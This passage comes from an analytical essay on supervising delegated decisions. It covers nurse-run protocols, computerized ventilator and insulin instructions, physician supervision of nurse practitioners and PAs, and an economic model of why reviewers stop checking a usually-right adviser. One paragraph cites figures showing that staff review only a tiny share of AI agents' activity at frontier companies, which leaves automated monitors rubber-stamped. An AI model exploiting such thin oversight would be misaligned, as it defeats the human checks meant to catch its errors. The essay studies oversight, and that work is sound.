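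Nurses who manage chronic disease under a protocol make more complicated choices, because they change drug doses over months. Shaw, McDuffie and colleagues (2013), in *Effects of Nurse-Managed Protocols in the Outpatient Management of Adults*, reviewed 29 studies, 26 of them randomized, for the US Department of Veterans Affairs. Nurses could adjust medication in all 29 studies and start a new drug in 20. Compared with usual care:

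- HbA1c, a measure of average blood sugar, improved by 0.4 percentage points in eight studies with 2,633 patients.
- Systolic blood pressure (the higher of the two readings) fell by 3.7 mmHg in 12 studies with 10,224 patients.
- Among 2,836 patients with heart failure in ten studies, there were about 36 fewer deaths per 1,000, with a confidence interval of 5 to 62.

The heart failure result is the most impressive in this literature, but the protocol may not fully explain it. Deaths fell more in programs that nurses ran mainly by telephone, and some programs also taught patients to manage their own condition. Regular contact with a nurse could have helped whether or not the nurse was allowed to change doses.

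A journal version, *Effects of nurse-managed protocols in the outpatient management of adults* (2014), covers the 18 studies of diabetes, blood pressure and cholesterol. It reports the same average improvements with wider margins of error, and the margin for total cholesterol now includes zero. It concludes that nurse-managed protocols "may have positive effects", which seems about right.

These studies measured benefits much more than harms. Only one of the 29 reported adverse events. In that study, the rate of severe low blood sugar rose from 1.5% to 3.1% under the protocol and from 1.5% to 2.9% under usual care, so the protocol made no clear difference. Only two studies gave direct information on whether nurses followed the protocol.

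### Instructions from a computer

In the late 1980s, Alan Morris, Thomas East and their colleagues at LDS Hospital in Salt Lake City were preparing to test a new treatment for severe lung failure. They worried that staff would give more attention to patients on the new treatment, which would bias the trial. To keep the rest of the care equal, 14 doctors and nurses agreed on rules for managing oxygen, which eventually filled about 25 pages of flow diagrams. The team then turned the rules into a computer program. After each new oxygen reading, the program displayed an instruction at the bedside, such as to raise the oxygen in the patient's air supply from 50% to 60%. The unit's ordinary staff either followed the instruction or overrode it.

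In *Performance of computerized protocols for the management of arterial oxygenation*, Henderson, Crapo and colleagues (1992) examined all 21,347 instructions for the first 80 patients. Staff followed about 64% of them for the first eight patients and 92% for the other 72. As in Groningen, the rate alone doesn't show whether staff were thinking about the instructions. The program had also improved, with the share of correct instructions (those that matched the paper diagrams) rising from 71.5% to 92.8%.

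For 12 of the patients, Henderson and colleagues also checked which instructions staff had followed. Staff carried out 97.5% of the correct instructions and 27.3% of the incorrect ones. These separate rates are a much better test of review than the overall rate of agreement, because they show that staff rejected nearly three-quarters of the incorrect instructions.

They could do this partly because they had learned to predict what the program would recommend. Many incorrect instructions came from outdated or missing data, for example when someone had changed the ventilator's settings but not yet recorded the change. A nurse or therapist at the bedside could see the real settings, so an odd instruction stood out. Correcting the record and running the program again became common among staff.

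Even so, staff followed 82 incorrect instructions. Henderson and colleagues denied that this was blind obedience. They argued that an instruction could differ from the diagrams and still be medically reasonable, that each step was small, and that nobody had reported a clinical error. The first two points are fair, but the third is weak because staff can't report a mistake they don't notice.

The program also worked in hospitals that had not developed it. *Efficacy of computerized decision support for mechanical ventilation* (East, Heermann and colleagues, 1999) reports a randomized trial with 200 patients in ten American medical centres. Staff followed 94% of the program's 38,546 instructions. Patients treated with the program had less organ dysfunction and fewer and milder lung injuries from overinflation. Survival did not differ significantly, though a trial this small could easily miss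 a modest effect on deaths.

The LDS group later built a program that recommends insulin doses for intensive-care patients with high blood sugar. At LDS Hospital, staff accepted about 94% of its recommendations, and blood sugar was dangerously low (40 milligrams per decilitre or less) in 0.08% of measurements. When other hospitals in the United States and one in Singapore used the program, staff accepted 92% to 98% of its recommendations, and 0.3% of measurements were dangerously low, below the 0.5% safety limit the developers had set beforehand. These figures suggest that the program was safe enough to use, but without a comparison group they can't show that patients did better than they would have under a doctor's own dosing.

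Some ventilators now adjust their own settings without anyone having to approve the change. *Automated versus non-automated weaning for reducing the duration of mechanical ventilation* (Rose, Schultz and colleagues, 2025) pooled 62 trials of such systems, with 5,052 patients. The comparison groups included patients weaned by staff under a protocol and patients under usual care. Automated systems shortened ventilation by about 24% (confidence interval 18% to 30%), and fewer patients needed the breathing tube put back in. There was little or no difference in deaths.

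Automating the adjustments doesn't remove every delay. Relias Media's *Automated Weaning*, a commentary on one trial, reports that patients on the automated system passed a breathing test after a median of one day but kept the tube for about two more. The system had reduced its support, but someone still had to decide to take the tube out. These ventilators also change only a few settings in response to the patient's breathing, so their good results are little evidence of how an AI agent that can order any drug through a hospital's ordering system would perform.

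### What happened when staff refused

At LDS Hospital, staff could override an instruction if the rules didn't cover the patient's problem, if an unstable patient needed immediate treatment, or if they saw a medical reason to challenge it. When a doctor challenged the logic, the whole team discussed and settled the objection. Over half of the 243 departures from correct instructions occurred with the first eight patients. Departures became more frequent again whenever the team added rules or new staff arrived.

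Sometimes the refusals showed that a rule was unworkable. Randolph (1996), in a thesis on software for weaning patients off ventilators, described a first version on paper that reduced the ventilator's support based on the patient's breathing rate. Staff found it hard to follow and often didn't. Brief spells of fast breathing also kept interrupting the weaning. Randolph replaced the rule with a different breathing test. *Evaluation of compliance with a computerized protocol* (Randolph, Clemmer and colleagues, 1998) explains that the computerized version recorded whether staff complied and, if not, why.

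The developers of the insulin program did the same on a larger scale. A clinician who declined a dose chose a reason from a menu or typed one. The developers used these reasons to revise the rules, and retested the program after every substantial change. Doctors at eight academic hospitals also reviewed the logic before using it. Some feared blood sugar might fall too low, so the group agreed that staff should retest after one hour instead of two when a reading was below the target range.

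This is faster than the yearly review of a standing order, and it gives reviewers more information. It depends on staff being willing to disagree and developers reading their reasons, so a doctor who approves every recommendation with one click contributes nothing to it.

Refusals also can't reveal a mistake that everyone shares. The insulin program originally aimed for a blood sugar of 80 to 110 milligrams per decilitre because an earlier study had found that tight control helped patients survive. NICE-SUGAR, a large international trial, later found that more patients died when doctors aimed for roughly this range than when they accepted higher levels. The developers then let hospitals choose a different target. The high acceptance rate and the low rate of dangerous readings hadn't revealed the problem with the original target, because both measured how well the program reached it.

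### Which tasks suited a protocol

Most of the successful protocols had narrow starting conditions. The patient already had a diagnosis, and staff could check the criteria without much interpretation. The LDS team left decisions to people when it could not write down the criteria. Its flow diagrams included the question of whether a patient needed a muscle-paralysing drug, but the program could not answer it because nobody had defined how.

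Staff could also measure the response to each step soon and correct a bad one. A ventilator patient's oxygen level shows within minutes whether a change has helped, and if it hasn't, the next instruction can reverse it. Blood pressure drugs take weeks to work, but a nurse can measure the result and adjust the dose. *Collaborative Primary-Care Workforce Models*, a 2026 review of nurse prescribing, lists similar conditions: a known diagnosis, a stable or predictable patient, an evidence-based plan for the medication, laboratory monitoring, and clear criteria for calling someone more senior. It warns that good results under these conditions don't extend to patients without a diagnosis or to every high-risk prescription.

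A task doesn't need all of these features. A vaccination can't be reversed, yet standing orders for vaccination are among the best supported, because the conditions are simple and serious harm is rare. Quick correction matters more for potassium or insulin, where a wrong dose can kill.

No trial varied these features to see which ones mattered. Researchers also tend to choose tasks they expect to suit a protocol, so there is less evidence about other tasks.

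Trials can also miss rare harms. Kollef and colleagues had 179 patients under a protocol. If none of them had suffered a particular harm, the true rate could still have been as high as about 1.7%, or 17 cases a year in a hospital that treats 1,000 such patients annually. Many trials are smaller. *Nurse-led weaning protocols*, a 2025 review, includes randomized trials with 122, 100 and seven patients. Pooling them helps only if the researchers looked for the harm and reported it.

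Trials also have people whose job is to keep the protocol going. At Johns Hopkins, a coordinator checked whether staff were complying and reminded them. When the 1996 weaning protocol went into wider use, no doctor or special weaning team gave daily input. Ely, Bennett and colleagues (1999), in *Large scale implementation of a respiratory therapist-driven protocol for ventilator weaning*, followed 1,067 patients over a year. Therapists completed 97% of the daily checks delegated to them and interpreted 95% correctly. But the breathing tests that should have followed needed a doctor's order, and doctors ordered only 46% of them at first and 65% after months of staff training.

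There is less evidence on the opposite problem, in which staff keep carrying out instructions but stop checking them. The LDS program ran for nearly four years, long enough for habits to form, but the figures showing that staff rejected most incorrect instructions come only from patients 25 to 36. It is unknown whether staff still did so by patient 80.

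## Scope-of-practice and supervision rules

The therapists who ran breathing tests under the weaning protocols needed permission under both the protocol, which limits what staff may do for a patient, and licensing law, which limits who may do it. But no protocol covers everything that a clinician might have to diagnose or prescribe. Nurse practitioners (registered nurses with postgraduate training) and physician assistants (PAs, who train to practise medicine alongside doctors) diagnose and prescribe, and many American states require a doctor to supervise them. The supervisor should know enough about the work to catch mistakes, but a doctor can satisfy most of the usual rules while knowing much less.

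### Who may act, and on whose responsibility

A state licence lets a person practise a profession within its scope of practice. If a state board suspends a nurse's licence, the nurse can't work as a nurse for any employer in that state. Software has no licence for a board to suspend, and Utah waived its licensing rules so that an AI system could renew prescriptions.

An employer can allow a clinician to do less than their licence permits. Hospitals do this by granting privileges, meaning permission to do certain kinds of work there. In September 2026 Wisconsin began to let experienced nurse practitioners work without a doctor. Reynolds (2026) explains in *Wisconsin lets APRNs practice without physicians* that a hospital there can still refuse privileges to a nurse practitioner who has no agreement with a doctor. ANA and NCSBN apply the same principle to delegation by nurses: an employer's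 policy may be stricter than state law but never looser.

Clinicians have some powers only when a particular supervisor grants them. The Georgia Composite Medical Board's *2026 Legislative Session* (2026) describes a rule that lets a doctor authorize a qualified nurse to prescribe the opioids hydrocodone and oxycodone in emergencies. The doctor must then send the board the nurse's federal drug registration number within 30 days. Without the doctor's authorization, the nurse can't prescribe these drugs, regardless of training.

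When a nurse delegates to another nurse or an aide, the guidelines from ANA and NCSBN require her to check five "rights", in the sense of getting each thing right:

1. **Right task.** The job description or the employer's written policies cover the task, and the employer has provided any training it needs.
2. **Right circumstance.** The patient is stable. If that changes, the person doing the task must tell the nurse, who then reconsiders the delegation.
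3. **Right person.** The nurse, the employer and the person taking on the task all make sure that he or she has the skills for it.
4. **Right directions and communication.** The nurse gives instructions for this patient, including what to measure and when to report back. The other person must agree to take the task and may not change anything without asking her.
5. **Right supervision and evaluation.** The nurse monitors the work, follows up afterwards, checks how the patient did, and stays ready to intervene.

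A standing order settles most of this in advance for every patient who meets its criteria. Under the five rights of delegation, the nurse instead considers one patient and one colleague each time she delegates. She can take the task back at any time, and the person who accepted it can't pass it on, so she always knows who is doing it.

An aide can measure a patient's blood pressure every hour, but the nurse has to decide whether a fall in it matters, because nurses may not delegate clinical judgment. The boundary is less clear on a ward, where the aide also has to notice when a reading looks odd enough to mention.

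Supervision of nurse practitioners and PAs works differently, because they make the judgments that a nurse may not delegate to an aide. The doctor can't give them complete instructions in advance and has to find out what they are doing in other ways.

### From independent practice to required supervision

The American Association of Nurse Practitioners (AANP) sorts states into three groups in its *State Practice Environment*. In "full practice" states, all nurse practitioners may diagnose, order tests and prescribe under the authority of the nursing board alone. In "reduced practice" states, the law requires them to have a career-long collaboration agreement with another health provider, or limits where they can do some of the work. In "restricted practice" states, they need career-long supervision, delegation or team management by another provider.

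*Nurse practitioner scope of practice by state* (Cortigiano, 2026) listed 27 full-practice states and Washington, D.C., in July 2026. A nurse practitioner can treat a patient alone in one state but may need a doctor's agreement to treat the same patient across the border. *Strict regulations on nurses with advanced degrees and training* (Farhat, 2026) reported that some nurses move to another state for this reason.

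Many states grant independence only after a period of supervised work. In Wisconsin, a nurse must first log 3,840 hours as a registered nurse, about two years of full-time work. She then needs another 3,840 hours in an advanced role with a doctor or dentist immediately available for consultation. The nursing board must approve her application, and it has signaled that it may discipline anyone who starts practising alone without approval. *APRN Legislative Updates* (Livanos, 2026) reports that New Jersey's new law requires 5,000 hours and applies only in primary and behavioral health care. Hours are easy to count, but they don't measure how good a nurse's decisions were.

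An independent licence doesn't guarantee payment either. Medicare covers most nurse practitioners' outpatient services only if they collaborate with a doctor, and Reynolds reports that lawyers don't know whether CMS will accept Wisconsin's new law as meeting that condition. Some clinics may keep a doctor's name on file mainly to get paid. But another federal program, which offers $50 billion over five years for rural health care, encourages states to allow full practice by scoring them partly on AANP's map. New Jersey and Tennessee promised to enact full practice, and according to Livanos, New Jersey could have to return money if it hasn't done so by the end of 2027.

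PAs have gained less independence. The Hospitalist reported that by 2023, Utah, North Dakota and Wyoming had stopped requiring doctors to supervise PAs. The American College of Emergency Physicians (ACEP) is campaigning against such changes. ACEP's *Strategies to Combat Scope of Practice Expansion by NPPs* (2024) reports that 39 states limit how many PAs one doctor may supervise, with an average limit of four. These limits leave doctors some time for each PA but don't ensure that they spend it on supervision.

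### What the supervisor has to know

**Cosignature.** Doctors began cosigning PAs' notes in the profession's early years to show they were overseeing the work. Most states no longer require it, and the Joint Commission lets each hospital decide which entries need a second signature, according to *Chart Cosignature*, a 2019 paper from AAPA, the PAs' professional association. Like the later signature on a standing order, a cosignature usually comes after the treatment. To sign, the doctor needs to know only that the note exists.

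Reading the note carefully would be better, but the doctor still sees only what the PA noticed and wrote down. The same problem arises when they discuss a case. Kusterbeck describes a patient with leg pain whose PA suspected cellulitis, a skin infection, after an ultrasound of the veins found nothing. The PA discussed this with the supervising doctor, who didn't examine the patient. That night the patient came back unresponsive because a blocked artery had deprived the leg of blood. The lawsuit ended in a $5 million verdict against both the PA and the doctor. The doctor knew the PA's conclusion but probably needed to look at the leg to challenge it.

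A doctor's name on a chart can be even weaker evidence of the doctor's involvement than a signature. Melanie Heniff, an emergency physician and lawyer, told Kusterbeck that records software often inserts the name of the doctor on duty, even if only a PA or nurse practitioner saw the patient.

A few states require doctors to cosign a small fraction of a PA's charts, typically 10 percent. The doctor then has to know something about those charts, but the rule doesn't require any knowledge of the rest.

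Suppose a PA sees 400 patients a month and makes a serious prescribing error with eight of them. A doctor who reads 40 charts chosen at random has about a 57% chance of seeing at least one of the errors (1 − 0.9⁸). Over three such months, the chance rises to about 92%. But on average the doctor still misses more than seven of the eight errors each month, and finds the rest after the patients have gone home. A chart-review quota can therefore reveal a bad habit, but it can't protect most individual patients. The chances of finding an error are lower still if the doctor doesn't always recognize one on reading it, or if someone picks out easy charts for review.

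The supervising doctor also has to act on problems found in the charts. In the Indiana case *Collip v. Ratts* (2015), a patient died from a drug interaction. According to The Hospitalist, the supervising doctor had agreed to review at least 5% of a nurse practitioner's charts every week but admitted that he never did so weekly. The notes he did read made him worry about her prescribing, and he suggested that she attend a seminar on narcotics, but he never checked whether she went. He had found the relevant problem even with a cursory reading, so reviewing more charts would not have helped much without follow-up.

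A **written collaboration agreement** sets out what the nurse practitioner or PA may do and when to involve the doctor. At Arthur Apolinario's family practice in North Carolina, the agreement rules out surgery and requires extra training before anyone injects a joint alone. A doctor must know the clinician's skills and the kinds of patients who come in to write a good agreement, but can sign a standard form knowing almost nothing. Neither kind of agreement includes any information about how patients are doing after the doctor signs it.

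A doctor who only has to be available by telephone may know nothing about a case until the nurse calls. This arrangement works if the nurse recognizes when a case is beyond her, the ability an inexperienced nurse is most likely to lack. Georgia goes further. The Georgia Composite Medical Board's *Rule 360-32-.05* requires the doctor to be available for immediate consultation, or to name another doctor who accepts the terms of the agreement, and also to keep a record of observing the nurse on site. Direct observation is the best of these methods for learning what the charts leave out, though it takes the most time.

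A backup doctor can help only if they know they are the backup. In January 2019, a nurse practitioner at an urgent care clinic in Texas sent a seven-year-old girl home and told her parents that she needed only ibuprofen. The girl died of pneumonia 15 hours later. The supervising doctor was abroad and said he had arranged a substitute, but the substitute testified that she did not know about the arrangement. This was a serious failure of supervision, but even an available doctor could have helped only if the nurse practitioner had been unsure enough to call.

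### When supervision becomes a formality

Nurse practitioners who own clinics in states that require supervision must find a doctor willing to provide it, and they usually have to pay. *Supervision and Collaboration Requirements* (Battaglia, 2010) noted that supervising doctors were generally paid, and that a chain of in-store clinics advertised hourly pay for the role. In Georgia, many clinics paid their doctors through outside companies. "Nobody's going to consult for free," said Robin Pingeton, a clinic owner, in WSB-TV's *Nurse practitioners say new guidance from state may end up closing down* (2026).

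A doctor can be paid and still supervise properly, and one who spends an afternoon reading charts should be paid for it. But the payment gives the doctor a reason not to object too often, because a clinic owner can replace a difficult supervisor with an easier one. In May 2026 the Georgia Composite Medical Board, which licenses doctors, issued a statement on supervision that in effect barred nurse practitioners and their clinics from paying the doctors who supervised them. The board presented this as a way to protect patients, particularly at the growing number of clinics that sell intravenous fluids and vitamins, according to Teegardin (2026), in *Nurses concerned about Georgia medical board’s announcement on IV clinics*.

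The Georgia lawyer Angelik Holloway argues that the law hadn't changed, but that many providers had come to rely on a gray area. As she reads the statement, the board will now judge supervision by how the relationship "actually functions", not just by its paperwork. This is the right test, but it is much harder to apply. A board can check a signed agreement in a minute, but it has to question people and read records to find out whether a doctor ever discussed a patient.

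The nurses replied that the board had reinterpreted its rules after 15 years and that clinics would close, especially in rural areas. WABE's *Nurses warn that new interpretation of Georgia law will mean less care* describes a heated legislative hearing that June between nurses and physicians' representatives. Both sides could be right, because if the supervision was mostly nominal, banning the payments would end an arrangement that provided little real oversight, but patients would lose their clinic as long as the law still required a supervisor whom nobody could pay.

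Since 2019 the US Department of Justice has prosecuted doctors and nurse practitioners for fraud over orders they signed for telehealth companies. In a typical scheme, telemarketers called Medicare patients and filled in orders for back braces or genetic tests, and a clinician signed them for a fee, often without speaking to the patient. In 2023 a federal jury in Florida convicted a nurse practitioner who had signed thousands of pre-filled orders. She attested that she had examined or treated the patients, but she had never spoken to many of them.

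These prosecutions depend on money and false statements. The clinician certified an examination that hadn't happened, and Medicare paid for something the patient didn't need. Neither is true of a doctor who cosigns 30 truthful notes without reading them, so fraud law probably does little to prevent ordinary inattention.

Doctors employed by hospitals usually get no extra pay for supervising, unlike the supervisors in Georgia, and may get no extra time for it, according to William Sullivan, an emergency physician and attorney who spoke to The Hospitalist. ACEP also criticizes employers who require supervision without providing the time or education for it. Doctors who aren't given time to supervise can be expected to sign without reading.

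### Whether supervision makes care better

Physician groups see supervision as protection for patients. ACEP points out that a nurse practitioner needs at least 500 clinical hours of training and a doctor at least 12,000, and argues that emergency patients in particular need someone who can recognize rare and dangerous conditions. Groups representing nurse practitioners and PAs see supervision as a burden without a benefit. AAPA argues that having to cosign every order leaves doctors less time for patients, and that each practice should decide what to review. It adds that a doctor new to a team might sensibly choose to read some of a PA's charts at first.

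Each side also has money at stake. Independent nurse practitioners compete with doctors at lower prices, and doctors would lose the fees for supervising them. Battaglia quotes an American Medical Association representative who said in a 1992 article that "you maintain control by maintaining control of the money". These financial motives are a good reason to look at the outcome studies, though they don't make either argument wrong.

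In the largest study of prescribing, nurse practitioners and primary care doctors wrote inappropriate prescriptions at almost the same rate. Johnny Huynh and colleagues, writing in the *Annals of Internal Medicine* in October 2023, examined Medicare prescriptions from 2013 to 2019 for people aged 65 and over in 29 states where nurse practitioners could prescribe. They counted a prescription as inappropriate if it went against the Beers Criteria, a standard guide to drugs that are risky for older people. The adjusted rates were 1.66 inappropriate prescriptions per 100 for 23,669 nurse practitioners and 1.68 for 50,060 primary care doctors (HealthDay News, 2023).

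Stanford Health Policy's *Nurse Practitioners Prescribing Medication for Older Patients* reports that nurse practitioners were overrepresented among both the best and the worst prescribers. If doctors had to review the same share of every nurse practitioner's charts, they would spend much of their time on people who prescribe better than most doctors. It would make more sense to find the worst prescribers in either profession and review their work closely. Rates of inappropriate prescribing also differed much more between states than between the two professions within a state.

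This study is good evidence against the claim that nurse practitioners are generally worse prescribers than doctors, but weak evidence about anything else. It compares the two groups, so it can't show directly what supervision adds, and a list of risky drugs can't show whether the diagnosis was right.

In emergency departments, the results favor doctors. ACEP cites a 2022 study by Chan and Chen, who followed Veterans Health Administration emergency departments for three years. Patients of nurse practitioners working without supervision stayed 11% longer than patients of emergency physicians and had 20% more preventable hospitalizations within 30 days. The difference in setting is a more likely explanation for the conflict with the *Annals* study than rivalry between researchers, because David Chan co-wrote both. Nurse-run protocols worked well under conditions that included a known diagnosis,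 and emergency patients often arrive without one.

ACEP also cites the Hattiesburg Clinic in Mississippi, where monthly Medicare spending per patient was $43 higher when the patient's main clinician was not a doctor, or $119 higher after adjustment for patient complexity. The clinic then ended independent care by nurse practitioners. These figures come from one clinic, and higher spending doesn't necessarily mean worse health.

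Neither of these comparisons shows that a supervising doctor would have closed the gap. If doctors in the veterans' hospitals had cosigned the nurse practitioners' charts at the end of each shift, the patients would already have been discharged or admitted by then.

Many states suspended supervision rules in 2020 so that more clinicians could work during the pandemic, which allowed a more direct test of those rules. Livanos, who handles government affairs for the nursing boards' national council, describes a study of disciplinary records in 27 states that found no rise in cases against advanced practice nurses during the suspension. She takes this as evidence that the restrictions have nothing to do with patient safety.

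That goes too far, because a mistake enters a disciplinary record only if someone notices it, complains, and persuades a board to act, which can take years. The finding makes a large, obvious increase in misconduct unlikely, but it doesn't measure missed diagnoses. In the same research's survey of more than 16,500 advanced practice nurses, those in rural areas, private outpatient clinics and places short of health workers were more likely to say that the waiver had helped their practice. This is better evidence that supervision rules limit access to care, though it comes from the nurses who are subject to those restrictions.

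The case for cosignatures and chart quotas as general safeguards looks weak. None of these studies tests either measure on its own, and the best evidence for involving doctors comes from emergency care and concerns doctors who see the patients themselves.

### Liability for patients the supervisor never saw

A doctor can owe damages when a nurse practitioner or PA harms a patient the doctor has never met. Courts can hold a doctor who employs the nurse practitioner or PA responsible as the employer. They can also find that the doctor supervised badly, and they often look at whether the doctor followed the collaboration agreement. The Hospitalist reports that 82% of claims against nurse practitioners from 2011 to 2016 also named the supervising physician.

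Summer Ghaith and Rachel Lindor of the Mayo Clinic examined 144 malpractice cases from 1985 to 2020 involving nurse practitioners or physician assistants. Kusterbeck reports that 96 of the cases, or two-thirds, named the supervising physician. That physician had seen the patient in only five of the 96 and had heard about the patient in another 17. In 51, it was unclear whether the physician had done either.

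Lawyers often name everyone who might have to pay, so these figures overstate how often supervisors lose. In the 144 cases, courts found the supervising physician negligent in 25.7%, the parties settled in 27.8%, and the supervisor was not liable in 37.5%. The outcome of the rest is unknown.

A physician who signs a PA's note can nevertheless be held liable for the PA's mistake. In 2016 a New York jury held an emergency physician 40% liable for a $7 million judgment. The physician had signed the PA's note but had never seen the patient, who had leg pain. The PA had diagnosed a muscle strain and sent him home, but pressure was building up inside his leg and damaging the nerves.

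In a 2006 Florida case, the court dropped the nurse practitioner from the suit even though she had made the wrong diagnosis. She had given the supervising doctor all the information he needed, but he didn't look at the chart, although his agreement with her required it. The court said that he could have reached the correct diagnosis "had he been attentive". Under this reasoning, a supervisor who doesn't read the chart is at fault for that failure and can't use it as an excuse.

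The threat of a lawsuit sometimes makes doctors supervise more carefully. Apolinario, who expects to be named in any suit against his staff, meets with them regularly and makes sure they keep up to date. But Lindor told Kusterbeck that many emergency physicians don't realize they are exposed to liability until someone sues, so the threat can't affect how they supervise before then. Lawsuits also correct habits slowly, since the cases in Lindor's study took a median of five years to resolve.

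Liability may also change the paperwork more than the care. Heniff recommends that doctors who must sign charts for patients they had no chance to see add a note that they read and signed the chart because the rules required it, without seeing the patient. This honest note gives later readers much more information than a bare signature, but it doesn't help the patient, who has already left. Lindor would rather have hospitals give doctors time to supervise during the shift, but the doctor named in a lawsuit often doesn't control the schedule.

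When states loosen their supervision rules, liability shifts away from physicians. A 2017 study found that less restrictive laws reduced the number of payments physicians made in nurse practitioner cases by as much as 31%. An insurer reported that the share of malpractice cases against nurse practitioners that involved autonomous ones rose from 7% to 16.4% between 2012 and 2017. Neither figure measures whether anyone practised more carefully, and part of the insurer's increase may reflect growth in the number of autonomous nurse practitioners.

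Licensing boards could fill some of the gaps that lawsuits leave, because they can discipline doctors before a patient is harmed. According to Sullivan, they often sanction doctors for supervising nurse practitioners and PAs improperly. But boards need staff to investigate. *Underfunded Georgia medical board does little to stop doctors* (Teegardin, Robbins and Quinton, 2026) found that Georgia's board couldn't keep up with complaints or with its oversight of doctors who had several malpractice payouts, and that lawmakers had largely ignored a state audit's call for more funding. In November, *Georgia medical board among weakest in nation* (Teegardin, 2026) reported that the consumer group Public Citizen ranked the state next to last for serious disciplinary actions against doctors. Given the backlog, weak enforcement is a likelier explanation for the low rate than unusually good doctors.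 The same board has now taken on the job of judging whether supervision in hundreds of clinics is real.

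## Why reviewers stop reviewing

Some supervising doctors signed charts unread because they had no time, and others had a financial reason not to object. A reviewer with enough time and no conflict of interest may also stop checking an adviser who is usually right. Economic theory explains much of this without assuming that anyone is lazy.

### How a good adviser gains real authority

*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) models a superior who has the right to decide and an adviser who makes proposals. Each can put effort into finding the best option. The superior succeeds with probability E and the adviser with probability e.

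If the superior knows the options, she picks the one she prefers, whatever the adviser proposes. If neither of them knows the options, they take no action. If only the adviser knows them, he proposes his own favourite, and she approves it because it will probably do her some good, while a blind choice of her own could be much worse.

The adviser therefore decides in effect with probability (1 − E)e. Suppose e is 0.9. If the superior is informed 80% of the time, the adviser makes 0.2 × 0.9, or 18%, of the decisions. If she is informed only 10% of the time, he makes 0.9 × 0.9, or 81%. Her formal right to overrule him in every case is the same in both situations.

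The model also explains why E might fall. Let B be the superior's benefit from her best option, and let α, a number between 0 and 1, be the share of B she can expect from the adviser's favourite. α is higher when their interests agree more. Not counting the burden of her own effort, her expected benefit is EB + (1 − E)eαB. She keeps looking into the options until the burden of a little more effort equals (1 − αe)B. This amount shrinks as e or α rises, so she checks less when the adviser becomes better informed or easier to trust.

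For example, when B is 1, α is 0.9, the cost of her effort is E²/2 and the adviser is informed half the time, she chooses an E of 0.55 and he makes about 22% of the decisions. If he is informed 90% of the time, she cuts E to 0.19 and his share rises to 73%. She loses most of her control, but her net benefit rises from 0.60 to 0.83. Roughly the same thing happened when the Groningen doctors left potassium control to a computer program.

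This result depends on her being right about α. If the true value is 0.3 and she still believes it is 0.9, her net benefit falls to 0.39, well below what she had with the less informed adviser. She may also take a long time to discover her mistake, because she now rarely knows enough to recognize a poor proposal.

Aghion and Tirole note that an uninformed superior can also protect herself from harmful proposals by refusing to approve anything until the adviser gives her evidence that rules out the harm. This works only if she can verify the evidence easily. Before approving a dose of potassium, a doctor could insist on seeing the patient's latest blood result and kidney function beside the recommendation.

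A superior also checks less when she has more work, because dividing her attention among several advisers means she learns less about each one's proposals. In the example above, a doctor with five equally good software tools would be informed about each tool's cases only about 4% of the time. Urgency has a similar effect, because investigating delays the benefit. If α is high enough, she approves at once without checking.

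In the model, this loss of control also benefits organizations. A human adviser who expects his superior to overrule him puts less effort into finding good options, so a busy superior encourages initiative. Aghion and Tirole find that a firm always does best to overload its managers somewhat. This argument doesn't apply to software, which doesn't try harder when nobody is checking it. A hospital that overloads the doctors who review AI recommendations loses the checks without gaining any initiative.

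Some organizations let the adviser act first and rely on retrospective review, checking decisions after they have taken effect. In the model, a superior lets a poor decision stand unless the loss from it is greater than the loss from reversing it. A doctor who finds a slightly excessive dose of potassium in yesterday's record may reasonably leave it, but the record then shows another approval.

### What it costs to check

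A single reviewer can do a simpler sum. Checking a recommendation is worthwhile if:

error rate × chance of catching an error × harm avoided > cost of checking

Suppose a doctor needs three minutes to check a recommended dose properly, and that this time costs $12. She catches half of the wrong doses she checks, and each catch avoids harm worth $400 on average. If 10% of the recommendations are wrong, a check is worth 0.10 × 0.5 × $400, or $20, so she should check. If the software improves until only 1% are wrong, a check is worth $2 and still costs $12. Checking breaks even at an error rate of 6%.

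Patients are safer after this improvement even if she stops checking. Out of 1,000 recommendations, 100 used to be wrong and she caught 50, so 50 reached patients. Now 10 are wrong and all 10 reach patients.

But if a software update or a new kind of patient pushes the error rate back up to 10%, all 100 wrong doses will reach patients, twice as many as when the software was equally bad and she was checking it. She is also the person most likely to have noticed the change. The sum includes only the benefit of correcting individual doses, but the hospital can also use checks to find out whether the error rate is still low. A doctor who considers one case at a time has little reason to count that benefit.

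The average error rate can also mislead her. A rate of 1% could mean 0.2% for 95% of patients and about 16% for the remaining 5%, perhaps those with failing kidneys. A check would then be worth about $32 for a patient in the small group and 40 cents for anyone else. She should stop checking most cases and check the small group carefully, but she can do that only if she knows who is in it.

Checking may stop being worthwhile for the supervising doctor much earlier than for the hospital, because she spends three minutes on it and the patient gets most of the benefit. The threat of a lawsuit gives her some added reason to check, but many supervising doctors don't know they could be sued.

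However careful a reviewer is, the number of cases she gets per hour limits how well she can check them. If a proper check takes three minutes, then even doing nothing else, she can check at most 20 recommendations an hour. At 40, she has to skip half or rush them all. Doctors at some insurers have had only seconds per case. If a hospital gives her more cases because the software saves time, it may remove the time for review without ever deciding to.

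The people who oversee AI agents at the companies that build them have far more to review. In *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026) calculate from company reports that people review less than 0.01% of the agents' activity. At Anthropic, automated monitors flag about 100,000 records of agent activity a week, and staff read about 50. At that pace, staff would need about two years to review an incident that produced 5,000 flags, though a company could presumably work faster in an emergency. Pistillo and colleagues argue that this volume forces reviewers either to rubber-stamp the work or to hand the reviewing to more AI agents.

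### Defaults, rare errors and shared responsibility

Ordering software often makes it easier to agree than to disagree. If the recommended dose is already filled in, the doctor accepts it with one click. To change it, she may have to find another screen, enter a new dose and type a reason. These steps add to the work of checking, so a doctor with a small doubt has a reason to accept the dose anyway.

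Unlike older software, a language model proposes an action and gives reasons for it. *Behavioural feasible set* contrasts this with a prediction, which is only one input to a decision. The reasons could help a doctor find a mistake, but they can also save her the trouble of thinking about the case herself, and then she may never think of a consideration they left out.

Errors also become harder to spot as they become rarer. Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner asked volunteers to look for tools in pictures of cluttered objects (*Rare items often missed in visual searches*, 2005). The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. These figures may not apply to a doctor, who reads recommendations rather than searching pictures. But if her chance of catching an error fell similarly, checking would be worth even less than the $2 in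 the example.

Checking good software is also dull. If 1% of the software's advice is wrong and the doctor has a 50% chance of catching each error, she finds a mistake about once in 200 checks, or once every ten hours. The errors she misses look like correct advice to her unless someone later traces harm back to them, so she may come to think the software is more accurate than it is.

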